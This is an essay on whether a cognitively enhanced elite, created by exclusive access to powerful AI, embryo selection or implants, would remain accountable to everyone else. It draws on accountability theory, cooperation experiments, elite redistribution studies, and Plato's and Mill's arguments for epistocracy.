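# Would Cognitively Enhanced Elites Stay Accountable to Everyone Else?

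## What enhancement and accountability mean here

Cognitive enhancement raises a person's ability to reason, learn or plan above what it would otherwise be. It might come from biology, brain technology or close work with an AI system. If only a small group (an enhanced minority) gets a large advantage this way, everyone else (the unenhanced) has to live alongside people who can outthink them. Philosophers, political theorists and people who work on the technologies disagree about whether such a minority would keep serving the interests of the unenhanced, and whether the unenhanced could make it do so.

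Suppose three hundred people at one company have an AI system far stronger than anything the public can use. They propose replacing a country's pension system and promise that nearly every pensioner will end up better off. The AI needs forty thousand pages to explain how the new scheme interacts with taxes, migration and the bond market. Parliament's economists study it for a year with their weaker tools. They find no mistakes, but they can't tell why the scheme should work, and the results won't be known for thirty years. The group may be sincere, and it may be right, but parliament still has to decide whether to trust it.

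Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache wrote in 2007 that "an enhanced cognitive elite may gain socially significant amounts of power", through income, strategic planning and influence over others. Veit (2018), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, quotes them but is less worried, partly because he defines enhancement differently. He borrows a definition from Julian Savulescu and colleagues, under which a change counts as human enhancement only if it raises someone's chances of leading a good life. Savulescu's candidate traits include honesty and a sense of fairness, so this definition includes some good character. A narrower definition, covering only improvements in the ability to think, suits questions about power better because it doesn't assume that clever people are also kind.

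### Three routes to an enhanced minority

The nearest route to enhancement by far is exclusive use of powerful AI. The technology already works, and adults can start using it today without having surgery or waiting for a child to grow up. As of late 2026, the strongest systems carry out long stretches of expert work on their own, so someone who can afford to run many copies has something closer to a research staff than a tool. An enhanced minority forms when insiders have a much better system than the best one the public can get. Cost or secrecy could create that gap, and developers have already limited some models to selected organisations.

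IQ points can't measure the size of the gain, because the user's own mind stays the same. The group gains only as far as it can steer the system. If the three hundred can't understand the pension scheme either, they are in much the same position as parliament, except that they control the machine.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) notes that leaders of the major AI laboratories predict superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within years, though they have a commercial interest in saying so. Rost also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, but the survey deserves less weight now because it predates most of the recent progress. Whichever forecast is right, a single new model can widen the AI gap, which can narrow just as quickly when the public gets the same model.

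Brain implants are much further off as a source of superior ability. The best-known devices help patients regain what illness or injury took away, such as electrodes that calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease or arrays that let a paralysed person move a cursor by intending to. There seems to be no measured case of an implant making a healthy person reason or learn better, so any estimate of the size or date of such a gain would be a guess. In 2018 Veit treated such chips as a prospect, possibly a prohibitively expensive one, and they still seem to be only a prospect. An implant might matter sooner as a faster connection to an AI system, though it's unclear how much the speed would help someone who can already read and talk.

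Genetic selection, by contrast, is already on sale. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a company can read the embryos' DNA and give each one a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of very many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports the projections of Nucleus, an American start-up. Nucleus expects the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos from the same parents to differ by 14.3 IQ points on average, or by 10.8 points if there are five embryos. Parents without the test would be unlikely to pick the lowest-scoring embryo every time, so the fair comparison is between the highest-scoring embryo and an average one. With ten embryos, that projected advantage is about 7.2 points.

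That number is easy to check roughly. As The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, the calculation needs only the amount of genetic variation among siblings and the accuracy of the score within families. IQ has a standard deviation of 15. Nucleus's model explains about 19% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.19, or 0.44. Siblings show about half the genetic variance that strangers do, which brings in a factor of √0.5, or 0.71. And the best of ten random draws lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So:

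gain ≈ 15 × 0.44 × 0.71 × 1.54 ≈ 7.2 IQ points

The last factor grows slowly. A hundred embryos instead of ten would raise it to about 2.5, for a gain of just under 12 points.

All of this is a projection, because Nucleus evaluated its predictions on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a British research database, not on children born after selection. Other scores predict less well. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that such scores explain at most 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. Part of that reflects differences between families, which don't help parents choose between siblings. Using 11% in the formula lowers the gain to about 5.4 points at best. A transfer can also fail, and the parents then move to the next embryo in the ranking.

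In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ and several other traits; Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening of embryos is not ready for clinical use, and its ethics committee, in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), opposes any use of it to select nonmedical traits.

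Even at face value, a gain of 7.2 points would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. That is a real advantage, but nowhere near a different kind of mind. D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already paying for a chance at this advantage while others can't afford to. The effect is bigger at the extremes. If a group's average rises by that much and its spread stays the same, about four times as many of its members will score above 145. Progress has also been quick. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern calculated that the best polygenic score of 2016 would yield about 3 points from ten embryos. But Gwern put the ceiling for that kind of score at 9 points, so a single round of selection among ten may not have much further to go. A child conceived in late 2026 also won't turn thirty until 2057.

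Editing an embryo's DNA could in principle pass that ceiling, since it can introduce variants that neither parent carries. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that new techniques can edit embryo genes accurately but carry risks that rule out clinical use for now. Clinics can't yet offer even one safe edit, and editing for intelligence would take a great many at once because it depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects.

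Whether any of this produces a lasting enhanced minority depends on access. Veit expects markets to spread enhancements that pay off, because banks would lend for them as they do for education, and employers might buy them for staff. He also cites a suggestion that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and focused, helps the less able more than the very able. His argument works reasonably well for a cheap pill but badly for an AI system that its owners won't sell.

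tsvibt, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, sees two dangers where few people have an empowering technology. People who already reject the majority's moral rules might capture it and escape regulation, or the people with access might start to drift away from those rules. tsvibt, who works on amplifying human intelligence and favours it, thinks wide access has the opposite effect, because it also strengthens the majority that does the regulating.

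### What it takes to hold someone to account

Accountability once meant that subjects answered to rulers. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) recounts that in 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they owned, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. In the modern sense, the authorities answer to citizens instead.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a parliament, a court or even a single journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Rost condenses this into transparency, answerability and sanctionability. In a sports club, for example, transparency means that the treasurer has to send the members the accounts every year.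 Answerability means that when a member asks at the annual meeting why the new roof cost twice the estimate, the treasurer has to reply and take follow-up questions. If the reply is poor, the members can sanction the treasurer by electing someone else.

Bovens defines accountability narrowly. He excludes publishing information, because perhaps nobody in particular will scrutinise it, and consulting people, because consultation comes before a decision and account-giving comes after. Sanctions must be possible, but the forum need not use them, and they can be informal. For example, Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, lost her public standing through the bad publicity that followed allegations of nepotism. The forum also need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman usually can't force an agency to change, but can expose it to a parliament that will press the minister.

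The pension group could formally meet all these conditions. It has published forty thousand pages and will answer any question, and parliament can repeal the scheme whenever it likes. But parliament has no way to tell a good answer from a bad one, or to know when repeal would be wise. Johan Olsen's description of accountability, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, shows this problem more clearly than the three labels do. It includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", which somebody on the forum's side has to be able to do.

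### Acting for people who know less

A mechanic tells a driver that the car's brake discs need replacing, and the driver can't tell whether that is true. Economists and political scientists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal (the driver) relies on an agent (the mechanic) who knows more and may want something different. The problem comes from the combination, because a mechanic who didn't profit from the repair would have little reason to mislead the driver, and a driver who understood brakes would be hard to mislead.

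The driver can deal with this without learning to fix brakes. He or she can get a second opinion, ask for a guarantee, or go elsewhere next time if the squeal comes back within a week. Legislatures do something similar when they hand power to a central bank or a regulator. According to Rost, such delegation works because the legislature can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the power back. Rost warns that a large enough difference in ability could reverse the relationship, with the agent understanding the principal far better than the principal understands the agent. The pension group's AI, for example, might predict quite accurately which arguments would win over which members of parliament.

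The model fits an enhanced minority imperfectly because it assumes that someone has delegated power, as Parliament does when it appoints a central bank's governors. Nobody appointed the three hundred, and if their influence comes from owning the best AI, there may be no grant of power to withdraw. Bovens's definition is more useful here because his forums don't have to be principals. For example, a court can hold a minister to account without having appointed the minister.

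### Goodwill and accountability

Goodwill is wanting to serve other people. A ruler can have either goodwill or accountability without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because a good ruler in a working democracy has both.

| | Others can question and remove the ruler | Others cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler cares about others | A conscientious finance minister who faces parliament every week | A kindly absolute monarch |
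| The ruler does not care | A mayor who repairs the roads only to win the next election | A dictator who empties the treasury |

The mayor's town gets its roads, and the monarch's subjects may do better still, perhaps for decades. But the subjects depend on the monarch staying kind and being right about what is good for them, and later on the heir doing the same. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. By that standard, even a perfectly benevolent ruler dominates people who cannot effectively contest what the ruler does.

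An experiment on whether able people are generous can help us judge whether an enhanced minority would resemble the monarch or the dictator, but it can't show whether anyone could remove that minority from power.

### Bounded and radical gaps

The capability gap is the difference in ability between those who hold power and those who oversee them. Rost distinguishes a bounded gap from a radical one. In a bounded gap, the overseers can still judge the work for themselves, even if they couldn't do it. Legislators can't run a central bank, but they can see what happened to prices and call in other economists. In a radical gap, overseers can no longer judge the work, and must either trust the powerful or refuse them blindly. Rost argues that safeguards that normally work independently would then begin to fail together.

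Rost is writing about artificial superintelligence, and defines the comparability that would be lost as rough parity of "cognitive architecture". Enhanced humans would mostly keep a human architecture, so how far the argument applies to them is an open question. Embryo selection at 7 points a child leaves a clearly bounded gap. A small group's sole use of a very strong AI could plausibly open a radical gap, and it is the only one of the three routes that could do so soon.

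The boundary also depends on the task and the overseers' tools. Anyone can see whether a bridge is standing, but a pension scheme that pays out in thirty years is much harder to judge, even when its designers are only moderately cleverer than their critics. Parliament's economists would be much better able to judge the scheme if they had the same AI as the company.

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what to expect. Some think that greater ability brings greater concern for others, in which case weak accountability would do less damage. Some think that competence gives a right to power, while their opponents say the pension group could be entirely correct and still have no authority over pensioners. People also disagree about whether elites would still depend on everyone else. Elites have generally needed other people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, but a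 minority with powerful AI might not. If that minority neither cared about the unenhanced nor needed them, how the unenhanced fared would depend on whether less able people can check more able ones.

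## The view that greater ability brings greater concern for others

In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, four Oxford philosophers, including Jefferson, Douglas and Julian Savulescu, argue that enhancement could make people better citizens as well as cleverer ones, which is one reason to expect abler people to care more about others. They are answering critics who expect enhancement to benefit only the people who get it, or to weaken their ties to everyone else.

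### Enhancement as an aid to citizenship

They define a civic virtue as any ability, attitude or disposition that a person needs to be a good citizen. Some civic virtues are cognitive, such as knowing what the candidates propose and being able to find, remember and use relevant facts. Others involve motivation and feeling, such as wanting to vote and take part in community life, feeling solidarity with fellow citizens, tolerating people who live differently, and being open to changing one's mind when arguing with opponents.

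All of these help other people too. Everyone lives under the government that voters choose, so a voter who can recognise a bad budget protects others as well as herself. Solidarity makes people trust one another enough to cooperate on jobs that nobody can do alone, such as keeping a neighbourhood safe. Tolerance and open debate let groups with different values settle disputes without force or manipulation.

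Jefferson and colleagues see cognitive enhancement mainly as an aid to learning. They cite an estimate that completing an American tax return takes an IQ of around 90, so more than 20% of adults would be unable to do it. A drug or brain stimulation that helped people learn could enable more of them to follow a policy debate. Adults would also learn more from the news.

The argument so far covers only knowledge, and a well-informed person can still be a bigot. To link ability to concern for others, the four philosophers rely on research showing a correlation between the two. Michael Delli Carpini concluded in a review that better-informed citizens are more tolerant, follow politics more closely, and are more likely to vote and go to local meetings. Heiner Rindermann compared countries over the second half of the twentieth century and concluded that education and cognitive ability both promote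 democracy and the rule of law.

The causation behind correlations like these could run in the opposite direction, or a third factor could explain them, such as growing up in a family that talks about politics. Jefferson and colleagues acknowledge this and cite several studies that try to isolate the effect of education. But besides raising ability, schooling brings children together with other people's children and teaches them the rules of their society. Evidence that school makes better citizens therefore supports enhancement only if increased ability accounts for a good part of that effect, or if people use enhancement together with schooling. The philosophers themselves set roughly the second condition.

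An anonymous reviewer pointed out that doctors have prescribed methylphenidate (Ritalin) for decades and nobody has noticed a rise in civic virtue. The paper replies that the drug may not improve thinking much outside the laboratory, that nobody has combined it with serious civic education, and that other social trends may have outweighed any benefit. Any of these could be true, but decades of real use have still produced no positive evidence for the claim.

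The argument also works best if nearly everyone gets the enhancement. Jefferson and colleagues consider a society in which only one group has it and uses its better grasp of politics to lobby and manipulate for its own benefit. They reply that governments could spread access more evenly, and that informed people tend to be more cooperative anyway. They also imagine a country where every group becomes better informed to the same degree. Such a country would probably be better run, whereas the gains would cancel out if political skill only helped groups take things from each other. Political skill must therefore do some good beyond the contest between groups. An enhanced group that campaigned for competent economic management, for example, would help nearly everybody, whatever its motives.

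The thought experiment seems right, but it isn't enough to justify optimism about an enhanced minority. A skill can have some social benefit and still do more harm than good when only one group has it. The three hundred insiders with the pension scheme probably want a stable economy as much as pensioners do, but they are much less likely to agree with pensioners about how heavily to tax the insiders' company. The philosophers claim only that the benefit to society outweighs the harm in some cases. They concede that worries about solidarity are "justified if we are talking only about cognitive enhancement", so their case also includes moral enhancement, meaning changes to people's feelings and motives.

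The philosopher Michael Sandel fears that successful people will stop sympathising with unsuccessful ones. He argues that once people can buy ability, the successful may think that those who lack it have only themselves to blame, and may lose interest in paying for a welfare state. Jefferson and colleagues answer that many people couldn't afford enhancement, and that nobody is responsible for the embryo their parents chose. Sandel offers no evidence that the successful would overlook this. However, Jefferson and colleagues do think it would be fair to hold someone partly responsible for turning down a safe enhancement on frivolous grounds. An enhanced minority might or might not be generous in judging which grounds were frivolous.

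### Cleverness, wisdom and the harm a few people can do

tsvibt is mostly asking whether cleverer humans would make it less likely that AI kills everyone, but several of his arguments bear on goodwill. He thinks that people with more resources have more room to care about others and about the long term. As evidence he offers the centuries-long trend towards less war, more generous welfare and more liberty, which he thinks growing wealth may explain. (Ordinary people also gained votes and bargaining power over those centuries, so it's hard to tell how much came from kinder elites.) He also argues that wisdom and good judgement are difficult mental work, and that even people's values depend on how well they understand the world. More brainpower should therefore improve them.

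He also argues that good outcomes take more understanding to bring about than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but it takes a great deal of knowledge to do it in a way that helps. Extra intelligence should therefore help people who are trying to do good more than it helps people who don't care.

In the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he collects reasons why amplifying human intelligence might make things worse. He doesn't believe all of them, but some give him pause. One is that society has learned to bring up, understand and police people within the usual range of ability. It might be much worse at teaching its values to far smarter people, noticing when they lie or make mistakes, and enforcing punishments against them. Early users might also be unusually reckless or selfish, since they are the ones who ignored the reasons for caution. Growing up smarter than everyone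 around them could also make someone overconfident about when it is fine to break the rules.

He also worries that a large early cohort might form a close community whose members share the same blind spots and correct each other less than strangers would, and that everyone else might trust them too much. His broadest worry is that people would become more capable without becoming wiser, which he compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

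He counts empathy and wisdom as part of intelligence in the broad sense, but not kindness. He expects that in practice people would raise whatever they can measure, which is mostly IQ. He also assumes that everyone can get the technology, so his overall optimism doesn't apply to a world where only a few can.

Savulescu has also argued for the other side. In 2008, he and the philosopher Ingmar Persson wrote about the perils of cognitive enhancement and what they called the urgent imperative to improve humanity's moral character. As Gordon and Ragonese summarise the argument in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, the world's population is so large that some people will want to do terrible things. Cognitive enhancement would make those people better at developing and using biological or nuclear weapons, possibly good enough to threaten humanity's survival. Persson and Savulescu therefore argue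 that nobody should pursue cognitive enhancement without also pursuing moral enhancement, particularly of altruism and empathy.

This can be true even if ability makes the average person kinder. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they knew how to make one. In a world of eight billion, that is about eight thousand people. An enhancement that made nearly everyone a little more considerate but gave those eight thousand the skill to make the virus would be a disaster. The civic virtue argument is about typical citizens, while Persson and Savulescu worry about rare ones, so Savulescu can consistently hold both views. The disagreement with tsvibt is more direct. He thinks the projects held back by a lack of ideas are good ones, while Persson and Savulescu think ignorance currently holds back some very bad ones too.

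The bioethicist John Harris objects to the delay. Persson and Savulescu admit that effective moral enhancement is a long way off, so their advice could mean postponing cognitive enhancement for decades while people die of diseases that enhanced scientists might have cured. Gordon and Ragonese add that the delay would defeat its own purpose, because moral enhancement needs major scientific advances that cognitive enhancement could speed up.

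Their solution has two stages. First, regulators would give cognitive enhancement only to researchers who are trying to develop moral enhancement. Second, if the researchers developed a safe and effective moral enhancement, everyone could have it, and anyone who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to take the moral enhancement first.

This only partly answers Harris's complaint, because cancer research, for example, would still have to wait. It also starts by creating a cognitively enhanced minority who have not been morally enhanced. A few hundred researchers are less likely than the whole population to include a would-be mass murderer. But they would be designing the test of good character that everyone else must pass, so someone outside the group would have to be able to check their work. The entry requirement is also hard to apply to AI, because a company that owns a powerful system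 doesn't have to go through a clinic that could refuse it.

The drugs available so far are not very encouraging either. Jefferson and colleagues mention a study in which the antidepressant citalopram made people less willing to harm others in hypothetical dilemmas, and several in which the hormone oxytocin increased trust and cooperation in economic games. But a later study found that oxytocin did this only towards people the subjects saw as part of their own group. An enhanced minority that became more trusting and cooperative only among its own members would be no help to anyone else, and might be harder to control.

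### Clever players in repeated games

Economists have tested whether more intelligent people cooperate more, usually with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) used a version in which both players get 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again. When a match ended, everyone got a new partner.

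The subjects were 792 University of Warwick students across all versions of the study. They took a reasoning test on the first day and came back two days later. In the main version, the researchers put high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions without telling them. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but by the end the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%.

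That large difference supports the optimists less than it first appears to. When the researchers ran a version with only a 50% chance of another round, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session. Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people "are not unconditional cooperators". When asked why they had cooperated, high scorers were no more likely than low scorers to say that it was the right thing to do or that it made them feel nice.

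The expected payoffs help to explain this. A match lasts four rounds on average with a 75% chance of continuing, and two with a 50% chance. If a player's partner begins by cooperating, we can compare what the player would expect to earn by always cooperating or always defecting.

| Partner | Average rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects for good once the player has defected | 4 | 192 | 125 |
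| Defects for good once the player has defected | 2 | 96 | 75 |
| Cooperates whatever the player does | 4 | 192 | 200 |

Cooperating with a partner who retaliates earns a player 67 extra points in the longer game but only 21 in the shorter one. In both games, a player who trusts a partner who defects from the start loses 13 points in the first round. Players who care only about their own earnings therefore have a good reason to cooperate in the longer game and a weaker one in the shorter game.

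The last row matters most for an enhanced minority. If the partner can't retaliate, defecting earns a player 8 more points than cooperating and reduces the partner's earnings by 144, from 192 to 48. A purely selfish player would defect. We can't tell from the Warwick results whether high scorers would do the same, because their partners could always retaliate.

The high scorers were more consistent. The low-scoring groups lost much of their cooperation because players more often defected right after a round in which both had cooperated. The researchers compare this to goal neglect, where someone can state a rule but fails to follow it. In two other games, where breaking an agreement brings no short-term gain, both groups kept their agreements about equally well. So the experiment seems mostly to measure the ability to stick to a profitable plan, which is useful to other people but isn't the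 same as caring about them.

A game played only once is a better test of goodwill. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Burks and co-authors, in which one player could pass money to another, who then decided how much to pass back. People with higher IQ scores passed more when they went first. When they went second, they returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones. This is probably the best experimental evidence the optimists have, because the first player can't retaliate if the second keeps everything. But the abler players were rewarding partners who had already given them something, so people with nothing to offer would gain little from this kind of fairness.

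### When the abler player knows

In real life, clever people also deal with people less clever than themselves. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran the same game with 214 people in Heidelberg, half of them in sessions sorted by test score and half in mixed sessions. Over the first twenty matches, players in low-scoring sessions earned about 5.6 points less than players in mixed sessions and cooperated about 22% less often. Less able players in mixed sessions seem to have learned to cooperate from the abler ones, who earned less as a result. Players in high-scoring sessions earned about 2.5 points more than those in mixed ones over the same matches, though that difference later disappeared.

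This supports the optimists' view, but more able players became harsher in mixed sessions and were less willing to return to cooperation after a partner had defected. Proto and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of mistakes these players' partners made.

Participants in those sessions didn't know who was more intelligent, but members of an enhanced minority presumably would. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this knowledge in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They had 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt take a reasoning test and then play one of three games. In half of the conditions, players saw their own score and their partner's approximate score.

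In the prisoner's dilemma, which 100 of the participants played, abler players cooperated less when they knew that their partner had scored lower. Their odds of cooperating in the first round of a match fell by almost 80%, an estimated drop of about 12.5 percentage points in probability. The drop was bigger when the difference in scores was larger. Less able players' first-round earnings fell by about 2.3 points on average, while abler players' earnings didn't change significantly. But when abler players knew that their partner had scored lower, more of them also seem to have used strategies that forgive a defection once the partner cooperates again.

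In the other two games, both players earned nothing unless they coordinated, but each preferred a different way of coordinating. When the favoured player got 48 points and the other 25, abler players who knew they were abler pushed for their own preferred outcome more often, and their partners got the better deal less often than when nobody knew the scores. But when the split was 48 to 12, the abler players gave way instead.

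Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that, with so much at stake, the abler players expected resistance and decided that pushing wasn't worth it. The abler players may also have acted out of kindness towards someone who would otherwise get only 12 points, and their choices alone can't rule this out. If the researchers are right, the less able players did better when the abler ones expected them to fight back, which is closer to accountability than to goodwill.

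### How elites divide money

Other experiments study people who are likely to have power later, but don't measure their intelligence. The best known is by Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits, published in *Science* in 2015. According to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Economic Inequality*, they tested 208 Yale Law students in 2007, 2010 and 2013 and compared them with other groups of Americans. Each student divided money between themselves and an anonymous person, and the researchers varied the cost of giving. Giving cost up to 90 cents in some trials, while in others keeping the money reduced the total, according to Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*.

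Varying the cost distinguishes two preferences. People who care about equality give more to someone who has less, even if some money is lost in the transfer, while people who care about efficiency want the largest total and worry less about who gets it. Boston University reports that the Yale students favoured efficiency over equality by four to one, while American adults in general split about evenly. The study also found the students more selfish than the general sample. Markovits called the pattern an "eliteness effect" because it held in other elite groups too.

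The claim about selfishness hasn't held up well. The results compared in *Science* came from two different experiments, because the elite groups had played an interactive version of the game and the general sample a standard one. *Are elites really less fair-minded?* reports a replication that used the standard version for both and found no significant difference between the classes. If anything, the difference went the other way. *High economic inequality leads higher-income individuals to be less generous* (Côté, House and Willer, 2015) reports a related result, but a replication published in 2024 failed to reproduce it.

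Later work avoids the problem of self-interest by having people divide money between strangers. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, recruited 271 MBA students from two cohorts at Cornell, an Ivy League university, during compulsory classes, which reduces the risk that only unusually generous people volunteer. Pairs of online workers had competed at an encryption task for a $6 prize. Either a coin flip or their performance decided the winner, and each student then chose how much of the prize to move to the loser.

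The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if both workers get the same amount and 1 if one gets everything. When luck decided the winner, the students' choices produced an average Gini of 0.43, compared with 0.29 across four representative samples of Americans. That is equivalent to giving the unlucky worker about $1.71 instead of $2.13. When performance decided the winner, the figures were much closer, at 0.61 and 0.57. The difference in the luck case is less solid than the average suggests, because the students' result was statistically indistinguishable from two of the four samples.

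The students differed more clearly in how they responded when redistribution wasted money. In some rounds, every dollar they took from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents. This raised the Gini coefficient of the students' allocations by 0.21, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.01 in the one representative sample that had faced the same cost. Preuss and colleagues found much the same with Cornell business undergraduates.

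None of the MBA students stood to gain from their choices, which seem to reflect a different idea of what is good for people rather than selfishness. They could care about both workers and still think that destroying half the money is a poor way to help one of them. Many economists would agree, but people who need the help might not. That disagreement matters more if policy tends to follow what elites want. An enhanced minority could sincerely want to help everyone else and still make choices that most of those people would reject.

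The researchers can't say why the students differ from other Americans, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to intelligence. Business school may teach people to prize efficiency, or it may attract people who already do. Money alone doesn't seem to explain the students' tolerance of inequality caused by luck either, because a sample of Americans in the top 5% by income or wealth left a Gini of 0.27 after a coin flip, slightly less inequality than the general public left. A future enhanced minority would also be a selected group. If its members mostly came from a few AI companies, their views might resemble those of the people who choose to work there more than those of intelligent people in general.

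### Reasoning well towards the wrong answer

People with good intentions can still do harm if they are wrong about what would help, and intelligence doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. Jefferson and colleagues discuss confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information to fit what one already thinks. It can push people's opinions further apart even when they all have the same facts. They say extra ability might weaken this bias, but a cleverer person can also find better arguments for a conclusion they already like. They cite work by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak on this, and think education, such as scientific training, is the most likely remedy.

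tsvibt accepts that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks there are limits. Hardly anyone jumps off a roof because they have convinced themselves that they can fly. Self-deception is easiest when the danger is abstract or far away, and understanding makes a danger feel closer. Someone who knows how viruses spread will recoil from a used needle, although they can't see anything wrong with it.

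That is a fair point about dangers to oneself, but elites are usually far removed from the harm they do to other people. If the pension scheme goes wrong in thirty years, the insiders who designed it won't have to choose between heating and food. They would also have had a motive to believe in it all along, since it made them important and probably rich. Parliament would then face people who sincerely believed in the scheme and could defend it better than anyone else, even though they were wrong.

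### Beyond today's range

The experiments compare people whose IQs are fairly close. In the Heidelberg study with mixed sessions, the lower half had IQs between 76 and 106 and the upper half between 102 and 127. The projected advantage from embryo selection, about 7 points, is well within differences of that size. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to that form of enhancement, though most of the evidence comes from students playing for small sums.

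This evidence is a much weaker guide to the gains of 30 or 50 points discussed in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. In the disclosure experiment, trust fell as the difference in scores grew. If that trend continued, much abler people might see everyone else as too unreliable to deal with. But it might not continue, because they could also predict other people's mistakes and plan around them. There seems to be no data that would settle this.

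The games also gave both players the same choices and the same power to punish. A cleverer player could use the rules better but couldn't change them. Powerful people can often change the payoffs, for instance by making sure no one can retaliate against them. Someone who behaves well under fixed rules might still do so when able to change them, but these experiments didn't test this.

Extrapolating from IQ makes least sense for exclusive use of powerful AI, because it doesn't change the user's own mind. The civic virtue argument depends on people becoming better citizens as they learn more, but someone who gives a job to an AI system can get the result without learning anything. The three hundred insiders would approach the pension scheme with the same sympathies and blind spots they had before they got the system.

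## The view that people who know more should have more power

Some philosophers would give the pension group extra power if it really does judge pensions better than everyone else. They argue that because everyone has to live under the laws, the people who judge best should have more influence over them, so that the laws have better results. They don't need to assume that clever people are kind. A political system that gives more power to people who judge better is called an epistocracy, from the Greek word for knowledge.

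### Plato's ship and Mill's extra votes

In *The Republic*, Plato compares a badly governed city to a ship. The captain is bigger and stronger than the crew but a little deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they threaten to kill anyone who says steering can be taught. They drug the captain, take over the ship and help themselves to the stores. Someone who has studied the seasons, the sky and the winds could steer the ship properly, but the sailors call him a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing.

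Plato wants philosophers to rule, but besides having knowledge, they must love truth and care little for money. He warns that the most gifted people become exceptionally bad if they are badly educated. He compares ruling to navigating a ship, but a navigator's skill is in reaching a port that the passengers have usually chosen. Plato thinks philosophers would also know which destination to choose, because they would understand what is good. Anyone less sure of this needs another way to decide what counts as a good result.

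John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher of liberty, wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, but he did not want all votes to count equally. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he imagines two people who share a business and disagree about it. One of them has to give way, and he thinks it is worse if that is the person with better judgement. He applies this only to shared concerns. If a decision affects one person alone, that person can make it, however foolishly.

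Mill wanted to identify people with good judgment through a national examination. Since Britain had none, he suggested using occupation, with extra votes for foremen, bankers, graduates and members of the professions. He accepted wealth as a criterion only as a stopgap, because luck has too much to do with who gets rich. He also insisted that even the poorest person be able to earn the extra votes by passing an exam.

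Mill also limited the extra votes so that the educated could never outvote everyone else. In a town with 1,000 educated voters and 9,000 others, nine votes per educated voter would make the two sides equal, so each would have to get fewer than nine. Mill thought that people whom nobody can resist stop listening to reasons. He wanted every class to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason".

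### Mill's exception for India

Mill didn't offer Indians the same protection. According to *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos*, he worked for the East India Company from 1823, when he was seventeen, until 1858. The Company began as a trading business and came to govern much of India. Mill helped defend its rule when Parliament was about to abolish it. The Victorian Web describes a petition of February 1858 as one of the Company's last attempts to survive.

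Mill believed that Indians weren't yet ready for representative government, and argued that despotism was legitimate for them if it did the most to help them improve. The despot could be a minister answerable to the British Parliament or a permanent body of trained officials. He preferred the officials, with the government in London keeping only a right to inspect their work and veto it.

Mill had serious reasons. British voters knew almost nothing about India, and the people who could get Parliament's attention were English settlers and rich Indian landholders, the groups from which ordinary Indians needed protection. Making officials answer to the wrong public could do as much harm as good. Mill called responsibility to the governed "the greatest of all securities for good government", and said responsibility to anybody else gives no such security.

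By that standard, Indians lacked the best protection there is. The Company answered to what Bovens calls a forum, in London, but the people it governed had no part in it. Mill relied instead on the officials' training and professional pride, and on their having few ways to profit from governing badly.

Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, think Mill's theory is more careful than many critics acknowledge. Mill wanted despots to prepare their subjects for self-government, and he compared British rule with the real Indian princes it replaced, some of whom were brutal. But they find he never properly explains why foreign officials would serve Indians' interests, let alone work towards ending their own rule. Mill wrote that foreigners "do not feel with the people".

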